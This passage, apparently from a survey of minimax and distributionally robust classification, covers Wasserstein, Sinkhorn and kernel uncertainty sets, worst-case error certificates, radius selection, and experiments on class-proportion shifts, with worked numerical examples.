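$$\min\;\theta\alpha+\frac1n\sum_i\lambda_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad\alpha d_{ij}+\lambda_i+w_{j,y_i}\ge1,\;\;\alpha\kappa+\lambda_i\ge1,\;\;\sum_yw_{jy}=1,\;\;\alpha,\lambda_i\ge0,$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between examples $i$ and $j$, $\alpha$ is the price of transport, and $w_{jy}$ is 1 if the rule gives example $j$ the label $y$ and 0 otherwise. The requirement that $w_{jy}$ be 0 or 1 makes the problem non-convex. (Chen and Xie describe the numbers of variables and constraints as linear in the sample size. This is true of the variables, but there is a constraint for every pair of examples.)

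For larger samples, their algorithm MaxLin lets $w_{jy}$ take any value between 0 and 1, solves the resulting linear program, and gives each example the label with the largest $w_{jy}$. This rounding gives a value at most twice the optimum. A label that is not chosen had a weight of at most one half, so setting its weight to 0 raises $1-w_{jy}$ from at least one half to 1, which at most doubles it. Doubling $\alpha$ and every $\lambda_i$ then satisfies all the constraints again and doubles the objective value.

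In tests with 200 points, MaxLin's value averaged 5% to 12% above the best lower bound. MaxLin took about a third of a second at most, while the exact method took up to a minute on average. With 1,000 training points from three synthetic distributions, MaxLin's accuracy was 79% to 81%, compared with 72% to 73% for copying the label of the nearest example.

Chen and Xie also used MaxLin as the last step of neural networks that compressed each item to two features, which keeps the sample dense. MaxLin beat the nearest-example rule in all 15 comparisons on real data, by 0.3 to 7.7 points. It was at most 0.6 points better and at most 0.3 points worse than the best of three networks that used their own output layer.

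### Worst cases away from the training points

Other methods let the least favourable distributions spread over the whole space. The Sinkhorn sets of Wang and Xie add an entropy term to the transport cost, which penalises plans that concentrate on a few destinations. For a fixed rule, this changes the dual formula in one place. The highest net error that a class 1 example $x_i$ can reach becomes a soft maximum,

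$$\lambda\eta\log\int\exp\left(\frac{1-\pi(x)-\lambda c(x_i,x)}{\lambda\eta}\right)d\nu(x),$$

where $\nu$ is a reference measure, such as ordinary volume, and $\eta$ now sets the amount of smoothing. As $\eta$ tends to zero, the ordinary maximum returns. For positive $\eta$, the worst case spreads each example's probability over a region, with more of it where the net error is higher. Comparing the two least favourable densities then gives an answer at new points too. But the integral runs over the whole feature space, so with many features the designer has to estimate it by sampling.

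Kernel sets use a similarity score $k(x,x')$, such as one that decreases as $x$ and $x'$ get farther apart. Two distributions are close if the average similarity between points from different distributions nearly matches the average similarity within each. This measure of closeness does not involve transport, so the argument based on moving shared probability onto training points does not apply. A designer can still solve the problem on a chosen list of points, but the result is only a lower bound on the largest Bayes error.

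Flow models describe the worst case by a neural network that carries each point from the original distribution to the new one in many small steps. The method of Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Worst-case generation via minimax optimization in Wasserstein space*, follows a similar idea and trains the classifier at the same time. It replaces the radius with a charge for squared distance:

$$\min_w\max_T\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\Big[\ell(w,T(x))-\frac1{2\gamma}\|T(x)-x\|^2\Big].$$

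Here $w$ is the classifier's weights, $\ell$ is its loss, and the map $T$ sends each item to its worst-case position. A larger $\gamma$ penalizes transport less, so it acts like a larger radius. If $P$ has a density, then by Brenier's theorem the transport plan that minimizes expected squared distance sends each point to a single destination, so the search over distributions becomes a search over maps.

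The algorithm works with one movable particle $v_i$ per training example, which starts at the example $x_i$. It repeats four steps:

1. Draw a batch of examples.
2. Move each particle in the batch a little way uphill, by a multiple of $\nabla_v\ell(w,v_i)-(v_i-x_i)/\gamma$.
3. Move the weights $w$ a little way downhill on the average loss at the particles.
4. Adjust a second neural network so that its output at $x_i$ comes closer to $v_i$.

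The second network learns the map while the particles are still moving, and can then transport points outside the training set. The computation per round depends on the batch size, whereas the linear program needs a variable for each pair of training points.

### What the convergence theorem requires

The theorem of Cheng and colleagues has two main conditions. The gradient of the loss must not change too abruptly, which rules out the error count and makes a surrogate such as cross-entropy necessary. The second is a *Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition*. Write $h(v)$ for an item's loss at $v$ minus the transport charge, and $h^*$ for its maximum, which only one point may attain. Then for some $\mu>0$,

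$$h^*-h(v)\le\frac{\|\nabla h(v)\|^2}{2\mu}\quad\text{for every }v.$$

A point with zero gradient must therefore be the global maximum. Under these conditions, and with suitable step sizes, the algorithm finds weights at which the gradient of the worst-case penalised loss has norm at most $\epsilon$, in a number of steps proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$.

For small $\gamma$, the transport penalty is strong enough to make $h$ concave, so the second condition holds automatically. For larger $\gamma$, the condition must be assumed. Cheng and colleagues also treat the problem with the minimum and maximum in the opposite order, under conditions on every map that the algorithm visits. Without convexity, the two orders can give different values. All of the theorems concern the full distribution $P$ and do not cover the effect of a finite sample.

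In a regression problem with 200 points in two dimensions, the algorithm needed 751 gradient evaluations for the particles, compared with 1,078 for a method that solves for every point's worst position from scratch at each step. Both reached the same solution. The image experiments used 1,000 digits from MNIST and 2,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, and measured distance between compressed codes produced by a separately trained network. The gradients shrank steadily, and the learned map gradually turned test images into ones that the original classifier labelled differently. Cheng and colleagues report gradient sizes and selected pictures but no accuracy for the robust classifier, so the experiments show that the method runs on images but not that it improves classification.

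### The missing certificate

With the linear program, matching lower and upper bounds prove that the computed worst case is the true one.

Gradient ascent gives only the lower bound in this proof. The final particles represent one permitted distribution, so their loss cannot exceed the worst case. An upper bound requires the highest value of $h$ for every item, which gradient ascent may not find. Suppose that moving an item from 0 to 1 gives a net loss of 0.2, moving it to 4 gives 0.5, and the net loss is below 0.2 everywhere between 1 and 4. The particle climbs to 1 and stops there because the gradient is zero, and the computed worst case is less than half of the true one.

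If the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition held with a known $\mu$, the remaining gradient would bound the shortfall. With $\mu=0.5$ and a root-mean-square gradient of 0.01 over the items, the average shortfall would be at most 0.0001. A designer who can bound the curvature of the loss can calculate such a $\mu$ when $\gamma$ is small, but there is usually no way to check the condition for a neural network and a large $\gamma$. Starting the particles from several places may reveal a worse distribution but cannot show that none exists.

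The classifier's weights are also only a stationary point, so another classifier may have a lower worst-case loss.

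## What the worst-case error says about a classifier's reliability

The worst-case error that a solver finds for the minimax rule is a property of the uncertainty sets, even when the solution is exact. It bounds the probability of error on future items only if those items come from distributions in the sets.

### The guarantee and its condition

Let $P_1^\circ$ and $P_2^\circ$ be the true distributions, $\pi^*$ a minimax rule and $V$ the minimax risk. The guarantee is

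$$\min_\pi R(\pi;P_1^\circ,P_2^\circ)\;\le\;R(\pi^*;P_1^\circ,P_2^\circ)\;\le\;V.$$

The left inequality always holds, because no rule has a smaller error than the best rule for the true distributions. The right inequality holds if each true distribution lies in its uncertainty set, since $V$ is the largest error of $\pi^*$ over those sets, but it can fail otherwise. In the blood test with a total variation radius of 0.1, for example, the coin-toss rule has a worst-case total error of 0.70, but its total error rises to 1 if healthy and ill people both follow $(0.35,0.30,0.35)$, which lies 0.25 from the nominal distributions.

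Even when the guarantee holds, the true error can be far below $V$. This happens in the earlier example, where the classes have means $-2$ and 2 and standard deviation 1, if both classes are Gaussian.

| Rule | Error per class for Gaussians | Worst-case error per class |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised minimax rule | 0.052 | 0.10 |
| Threshold at 0 | 0.023 | 0.20 |

The minimax rule has half the worst-case error of the threshold but makes more than twice as many mistakes on the Gaussians. A lower worst-case error therefore does not imply fewer mistakes under the distributions that actually occur.

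The guarantee also assumes that the designer uses the minimax rule itself, including its randomised decisions and, for Wasserstein balls, its limits between the training points. $V$ must also be the true optimum. The experiments in *Efficient Large-Scale Learning of Minimax Risk Classifiers* allowed constraint violations of up to 0.01, so the computed risk could be too low by that amount.

For sets defined by averages, Mazuelas and colleagues work out how far the error can exceed $V$ when the truth lies outside the set. Their dual bound holds for any distribution, provided that its own averages $\tau_i^\circ$ replace the training averages $\tau_i$. The error of the minimax rule is therefore at most

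$$V+\sum_i\big(|\tau_i^\circ-\tau_i|-\lambda_i\big)\,|\mu_i^*|,$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the margin for the $i$-th average, $\mu_i^*$ is its coefficient in the solution, and all errors are per item. In the example above, $V=0.10$ and the margins are zero. Suppose that the true standard deviation is 1.5 instead of 1. For each class, the average of the squared feature is then off by 0.625, and its coefficient is 0.08 in absolute value. The bound rises by $2\times0.625\times0.08=0.10$, to 0.20.

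An average with a zero coefficient can be wrong by any amount without affecting this bound. A larger margin than needed on one average can also make up for a margin that is too small on another, so $V$ sometimes remains a valid bound even though the set excludes the true distribution.

The formula also lets a designer use one set of margins for learning and another for the guarantee. The designer can learn with small margins $\lambda_i$, chosen for accuracy, and then get a guarantee for larger margins $\lambda_i'$ by adding $\sum_i(\lambda_i'-\lambda_i)|\mu_i^*|$ to the minimax risk. If the margins increase from 0.01 to 0.046 and the absolute values of the coefficients sum to 2, the bound rises by 0.072. Computing the learned rule's worst-case error over the larger set takes another optimisation but gives a bound at least as tight.

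### The worst-case error of a particular classifier

The minimax risk measures how separable the classes remain under the allowed changes. If it is high, some permitted pair of distributions is hard to tell apart, so no rule has a low worst-case error. If it is low, at least one rule has a low error on every permitted pair. For any other classifier, such as a neural network trained on the same data, the minimax risk gives only a lower bound on the worst-case error and no upper bound, like the corresponding bound for classifiers under adversarial attack.

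The designer must therefore calculate the worst-case error of the classifier in use. When the set of distributions is defined by averages, Mazuelas and colleagues use one convex program to find any classifier's highest error over the set and another to find its lowest.

For Wasserstein balls, the adversary does best against a deterministic rule by moving the items closest to an error first until the budget runs out, as described earlier. *Adversarial classification via distributional robustness with Wasserstein ambiguity* (Ho-Nguyen and Wright, 2022) uses one ball around all the training data, in which items can move but keep their labels. Let $d_i$ be the distance from item $i$ to the nearest point where the classifier would get its label wrong, so $d_i=0$ if the item is already misclassified. Points on the decision boundary count as errors.

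At a price $t\ge0$ per unit of distance, an item contributes at most $1-td_i$ to the dual formula if it ends at an error, and at most 0 otherwise. With an average movement of at most $\varepsilon$, the dual bound becomes

$$\text{worst-case error}\;\le\;\varepsilon t+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max\{0,\,1-td_i\}.$$

The best choice of $t$ makes this bound exact.

For example, suppose a classifier correctly labels five equally weighted points at distances 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1 and 2 from the boundary, and the budget is 0.1.

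| Distance to the boundary | Probability moved | Budget used |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |

The worst-case error is $0.20+0.20+0.08=0.48$. At $t=2$ the bound is also $0.1\times2+0.2\times(0.8+0.6)=0.48$, so no permitted distribution gives a higher error. If instead each point could move at most 0.1, only the nearest point would reach the boundary and the error would be 0.20.

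Ho-Nguyen and Wright show that for small budgets, the worst-case error is the ordinary error plus $\varepsilon/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the distance from the decision boundary to the closest correctly classified item. Minimising the worst-case error therefore means first making as few training errors as possible and then maximising $\eta$, which is the *margin* of the classifier. For larger budgets, the average distance of the closest items matters more than the distance of the single closest one.

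The better of two classifiers can therefore depend on the budget. Compare the classifier above with another that labels the same five points correctly, each at a distance of 0.15 from its boundary. With a budget of 0.01, the first has a worst-case error of 0.10 and the second 0.067. With a budget of 0.1, the errors are 0.48 and 0.67. The second classifier has the larger margin, but none of its points is farther than 0.15 from the boundary, so the larger budget is enough to move more probability across it.

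For a linear classifier, the distance is simple to compute. If the labels are $y_i=\pm1$ and the score is $w^\top x+b$, a correctly classified item lies $y_i(w^\top x_i+b)/\|w\|$ from the boundary. Rescaling $w$ so that $\|w\|=t$ turns the search for the best linear rule into

$$\min_{w,b}\;\varepsilon\|w\|+\frac1n\sum_i L\big(y_i(w^\top x_i+b)\big),$$

where the *ramp loss* $L(r)$ is 1 for $r\le0$, falls in a straight line to 0 at $r=1$, and stays there. Because the ramp loss levels off at 1, a badly mislabelled example cannot dominate the result, as it can with the hinge loss. The ramp loss is not convex, but in experiments on three kinds of data, standard descent methods appeared to find the global minimum anyway. Ho-Nguyen and Wright prove that there is no other stationary point for a class of spherically symmetric distributions.

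### Bounds when the distances are unknown

The distance to the boundary is hard to compute for a neural network, so designers often rely on simpler bounds. One multiplies the budget by the loss's Lipschitz constant, and another uses the gradient of the loss at the training points. Neither works for the error count, because it jumps at the boundary and is flat everywhere else. The jump makes the Lipschitz constant infinite, and the gradient is zero wherever the count is flat, so the gradient bound shows no increase in error.

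*Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) bounds the worst-case loss of a fixed model without requiring the loss to be smooth. For each training item, let $\Delta_i(t)$ be the largest increase in loss from a move of at most $t$. If the loss counts errors and the item is correctly classified, $\Delta_i$ jumps from 0 to 1 at $t=d_i$, the distance at which the item can become misclassified.

The lower bound gives every item the same budget $\varepsilon$. An adversary can then move a fraction $\varepsilon/d_i$ of the item to the boundary, or all of it if $d_i\le\varepsilon$. In the five-point example with a budget of 0.1, the lower bound is

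$$\tfrac15(1+0.5+0.2+0.1+0.05)=0.37.$$

The upper bound uses the lowest concave function that lies above $\Delta_i(t)$ for every item $i$. This treats every item as being as vulnerable as the most vulnerable one. With a budget of 0.1, all five points then count as only 0.1 from the boundary, so the upper bound is 1. The exact value of 0.48 lies between the two bounds, but they are too far apart to be very useful here.

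For budgets up to 0.02, the upper bound $\varepsilon/0.1$ is the exact worst-case error, because the adversary only needs to move probability mass from the closest point. The certificate is therefore most informative when the budget is small or when the items are about equally vulnerable.

For neural networks, Chu replaces the certificate with an "adversarial score", a looser bound that can be calculated layer by layer. In a regression experiment on real data, this score was tighter than a Lipschitz bound and more informative than a gradient-based estimate. But all of these certificates apply to a ball around the training data, so they cover the true distribution only if the ball is large enough to contain it.

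### Choosing the radius

The direct way to secure the guarantee is to make each Wasserstein ball large enough to contain the true distribution with high probability. With $n$ examples and $d\ge3$ features, the necessary radius shrinks only at the rate $n^{-1/d}$ mentioned earlier. This is because the region within distance $r$ of at least one example has a volume of at most a constant times $nr^d$. Unless $r$ is at least of order $n^{-1/d}$, most of the true distribution lies outside this region and must be moved further than $r$ to reach an example.

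Suppose a class is spread evenly over a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. Wherever we place 1,000 examples, the average distance from a point in the cube to the nearest example is at least 0.41. With 1,024 times as many examples, it is still at least 0.21. A ball around the empirical distribution must have a radius at least as large as the corresponding bound to contain the true distribution.

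Xie and colleagues aim only for sets that contain some pair of distributions whose best classifier is also the best for the true pair. The true pair meets this condition, so the necessary radius is never larger than the one needed to cover the true pair. They derive a radius of the same order, $n^{-1/d}$, but with a constant that depends on both classes and tends to be smaller when the classes differ more.

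They obtain that constant by measuring the distance from each example on the wrong side of the true best boundary to the nearest example of the other class on that side. The resulting formula can be too small, because one example may not have enough probability to match several misclassified examples. Suppose the boundary is at 0, class 1 has examples at $-5$, 1 and 1.2, and class 2 has examples at 1.1, 20 and 21. The formula gives a radius of 0.07. But the example at 1.1 can match only one of the two misclassified examples, and the other must be moved back to the boundary, so the necessary radius is about 0.3. The order $n^{-1/d}$ still holds, because it follows from coverage.

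The minimax risk need not bound the true error, even with the weaker aim and its radius. Suppose that the true classes are normal with means $-1$ and 1 and variance 1, so that the best rule is a threshold at 0 and its total error is 0.317. If each uncertainty set contains only one normal distribution, with means $-3$ and 3 and the same variance, the best rule is the same, but the minimax risk is 0.003. With larger sets, the minimax rule may also differ from the best rule for the true classes, because it is the best rule for the least favourable pair of distributions.

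Cross-validation has a similar limitation. It tries several radii and keeps the one whose rule makes the fewest errors on held-out examples, without taking the minimax risk into account. In the three-point Wasserstein example, two radii gave the same rule but different minimax errors, and held-out data cannot show which error to trust.

A designer with enough data can bound the true error more directly. By Hoeffding's inequality, there is at most a 5% probability that the error rate on 1,000 fresh test items is more than 0.039 below the true error rate. This bound needs no uncertainty set, but it holds only while the data come from the distribution that produced the test items. The experiments of Xie and colleagues use five or ten examples per class, which leaves little data for a test set.

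### How close the minimax risk comes to the measured error

Mazuelas and colleagues compared their bounds with test errors on ten common datasets, using 20 random splits of each and a range of settings for the features. The bounds differed from the test error by about 0.05 for the randomised classifier and about 0.1 for its deterministic version. They were much tighter than PAC-Bayes bounds and more reliable than the bounds from a Wasserstein method that used the same radius for every dataset.

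The minimax risk was a good estimate of the error in these experiments, but not a guaranteed bound. The margins were only 0.3 standard errors wide, and a margin of that width contains a single true average about 24% of the time. With hundreds of averages, the uncertainty set almost certainly excluded the true distribution, so the estimate was not accurate because the set contained that distribution.

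The minimax risk was also useful for choosing settings. Mazuelas and colleagues picked the feature scale with the lowest minimax risk, and on all ten datasets the deterministic classifier's test error was within 0.01 of that of a support vector machine tuned by cross-validation. Cross-validation required training ten times for each candidate scale, while computing the minimax risk required one optimisation. The deterministic classifier was more accurate than the randomised one on nine datasets and equally accurate on the tenth, although its guarantee is weaker.

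*Robust Minimax Boosting with Performance Guarantees* (Mazuelas and Álvarez, 2025) applies the same approach to boosting, which combines many simple rules such as small decision trees. The uncertainty set bounds each rule's average agreement with the labels, with a margin of $1/\sqrt n$. The table gives the test error and the minimax risk in per cent, first with correct training labels and then with 10% of them flipped at random.

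| Dataset | Test error | Minimax risk | Test error, noisy training labels | Minimax risk, noisy training labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic | 22 | 20 | 22 | 24 |
| German | 27 | 26 | 27 | 29 |
| Blood | 20 | 24 | 22 | 28 |
| Credit | 14 | 16 | 16 | 21 |
| Diabetes | 26 | 25 | 27 | 28 |
| Raisin | 12 | 14 | 14 | 19 |
| QSAR | 15 | 17 | 20 | 23 |
| Climate | 7.5 | 9.3 | 9.5 | 15 |

With correct labels, the minimax risk is within 4 points of the test error on all eight datasets, but it is below the test error on three of them. It is therefore not a reliable upper bound on the test error, even on average over many splits.

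With noisy labels, the minimax risk is above the test error on all eight datasets. This comparison makes the minimax risk look like a safer estimate of the error than it is, because the minimax risk refers to labels of which 10% are wrong, as in the training data, while the test error refers to correct labels. A classifier with error $e$ on correct labels has error $0.1+0.8e$ on labels with this noise. On Raisin, for instance, a test error of 14% becomes 21%, which is above the minimax risk of 19%. After this conversion, the minimax risk is below the error on seven of the eight datasets.

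Mazuelas and Álvarez also prove a bound that accounts for sampling error, but it is too loose to explain these results. For example, with single-split trees, 14 features, 1,000 correctly labelled examples and 95% confidence for the averages, the rule can give a label with certainty only if the absolute values of its coefficients sum to at least ½. At that sum, the bound adds about 0.37 to the minimax risk, which is more than any test error in the table.

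### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

Critics often say that minimax methods are designed for conditions that hardly ever occur. Fauß and colleagues consider this criticism "sometimes justified" but say it rests just as often on misconceptions or overgeneralisations. They think whether it holds depends mainly on the type of uncertainty, so they usually prefer adaptive methods where good estimates are available.

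The criticism that worst-case methods are pessimistic can refer to the predicted error or to the rule itself. In the example of two equally common normal classes with 10% contamination, Huber's rule for a single reading is also the best rule for clean data, so only the predicted error is pessimistic. The gap between Chebyshev's bound and the Gaussian error likewise reflects pessimism only in the predicted error.

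The minimax rule is more cautious when only one item in ten belongs to class 2. Its error rate is then 3.0 percentage points higher than the nominal rule's on clean data and 6.3 points lower under the worst contamination. If these were the only two possibilities, the minimax rule would have the lower expected error whenever the probability of the worst contamination exceeded $3.0/9.3$, or about one third. The criticism is justified when contamination is rare, but it is much weaker when an adversary can choose the outliers.

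Fauß and colleagues also observe that minimax procedures often perform almost equally well under every permitted distribution. The worst-case error is then close to the error that users see in practice. For the coin-toss rule in the ageing-analyser example, the two are equal, so the prediction is not pessimistic. However, the rule also does no better when conditions are easier.

### When the worst case returns the ordinary classifier

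Another objection is that robust training may select the same classifier as ordinary training. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, study a single f-divergence ball around the joint distribution of features and labels. They prove that if classifiers assign each input a fixed label, the worst-case error over this ball ranks them in the same order as the ordinary error, as long as the worst-case error is below 1.

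An adversary in such a ball can only reweight items, and the most effective change raises the probability of all the wrong items by the same factor. The worst-case error $q$ therefore depends only on the ordinary error $e$. For a Kullback–Leibler ball of radius 0.1, it is the larger solution of

$$q\log\frac qe+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-e}=0.1.$$

| Ordinary error | Worst-case error |
|---|---|
| 2% | 10.9% |
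| 5% | 17.3% |
| 10% | 25.7% |

The worst-case error is higher in every row, but it always increases with the ordinary error. Minimising one minimises the other.

Surrogate losses do not solve the problem. Hu and colleagues show that for two classes, training with a convex surrogate against such a ball gives the same kind of solution as ordinary training with a steeper loss, which is more sensitive to outliers. On all eight datasets, the robust version had a higher ordinary error than standard training, by 0.1 to 5.6 percentage points.

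The result is correct, but it depends on the form of the uncertainty set. In a Wasserstein ball, the worst-case error depends on the distances between items as well as the number of errors. The two classifiers compared earlier both label all five points correctly, yet their worst-case errors are 0.48 and 0.67 at a budget of 0.1.

When each class has its own Kullback–Leibler ball, the worst-case error can also rank two rules differently from the nominal error. Suppose rule A has errors of 5% on both classes, while rule B has errors of 1% and 10%. Rule A has the lower total nominal error, 0.10 compared with 0.11. With a radius of 0.1 for each class, however, the worst-case errors are 0.173 on both classes for A, and 0.081 and 0.257 for B. The worst-case total is 0.346 for A and 0.338 for B, so B is now better.

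Randomised rules are another exception, even in the single ball. A rule that flips a fair coin has an error of 0.5 on every item, so reweighting the items cannot raise its error. A deterministic rule with an ordinary error of 0.30 has a worst-case error of about 0.515 at radius 0.1, slightly worse than the coin-flipping rule.

### Changes in the class proportions

Many uncertainty sets let the features change within each class but keep the class proportions fixed. In the ball of Ho-Nguyen and Wright, for example, items cannot change their labels, so each class keeps the proportion it had in the training data. A guarantee based on such a set may not hold for a medical test during an epidemic, when many more of the people tested are ill.

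When each class has its own set of distributions, reporting the two worst-case errors separately can give a tighter bound on the error rate than reporting only their total. In the three-point Wasserstein example, the minimax rule has a worst-case error of 0.2 on class 1 and 0.4 on class 2. If the classes are equally common, at most 30% of items are misclassified. If 90% of items belong to class 2, the limit is 38%, and it never exceeds 40% whatever the proportions. The total of 0.6 alone would guarantee only an error rate of at most 60%.

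Hu and colleagues build such changes into training. The designer divides the data into groups, and the adversary can change the size of each group but not the distribution within it. The adversary therefore can't pick out exactly the items that the classifier gets wrong. If the groups are the classes, the method protects against changes in the class proportions.

They tested it with a Kullback–Leibler radius of 0.5, which permits large shifts. A class that makes up half of the data could grow to about 95%. The table gives test errors in per cent for five of the eight datasets.

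| Dataset | Standard training, original proportions | Standard training, worst proportions | Robust training, original proportions | Robust training, worst proportions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blood | 22.4 | 62.3 | 33.4 | 36.7 |
| adult | 15.3 | 30.4 | 18.7 | 19.1 |
| letter | 14.3 | 36.6 | 19.3 | 22.5 |
| MNIST | 10.0 | 14.4 | 12.7 | 13.8 |
| satimage | 25.2 | 39.5 | 32.2 | 39.6 |

The blood dataset shows why the ordinary error can mislead. About 24% of its items belong to the smaller class, and the permitted shift can raise that share to about 71%. We can infer from the two figures for standard training that the classifier mislabelled roughly 86% of the smaller class and only 2% of the larger one. Robust training brought the errors on the two classes much closer together but raised the ordinary error by 11 points. On satimage, it raised the ordinary error by 7 points without reducing the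 error under the worst proportions.

The mix of subgroups within a class can also change. This alters the class-conditional distribution, so reporting the error for each class is not enough unless the uncertainty set includes the change. Hu and colleagues tested this by merging the original classes of four datasets into broader ones and treating the original classes as subgroups. On the letter dataset, standard training gave an error of 17.5% on the original mix of subgroups and 52.1% on the worst mix. Training against such shifts reduced the worst-case error to 43.0% but raised the error on the original mix to 34.2%.
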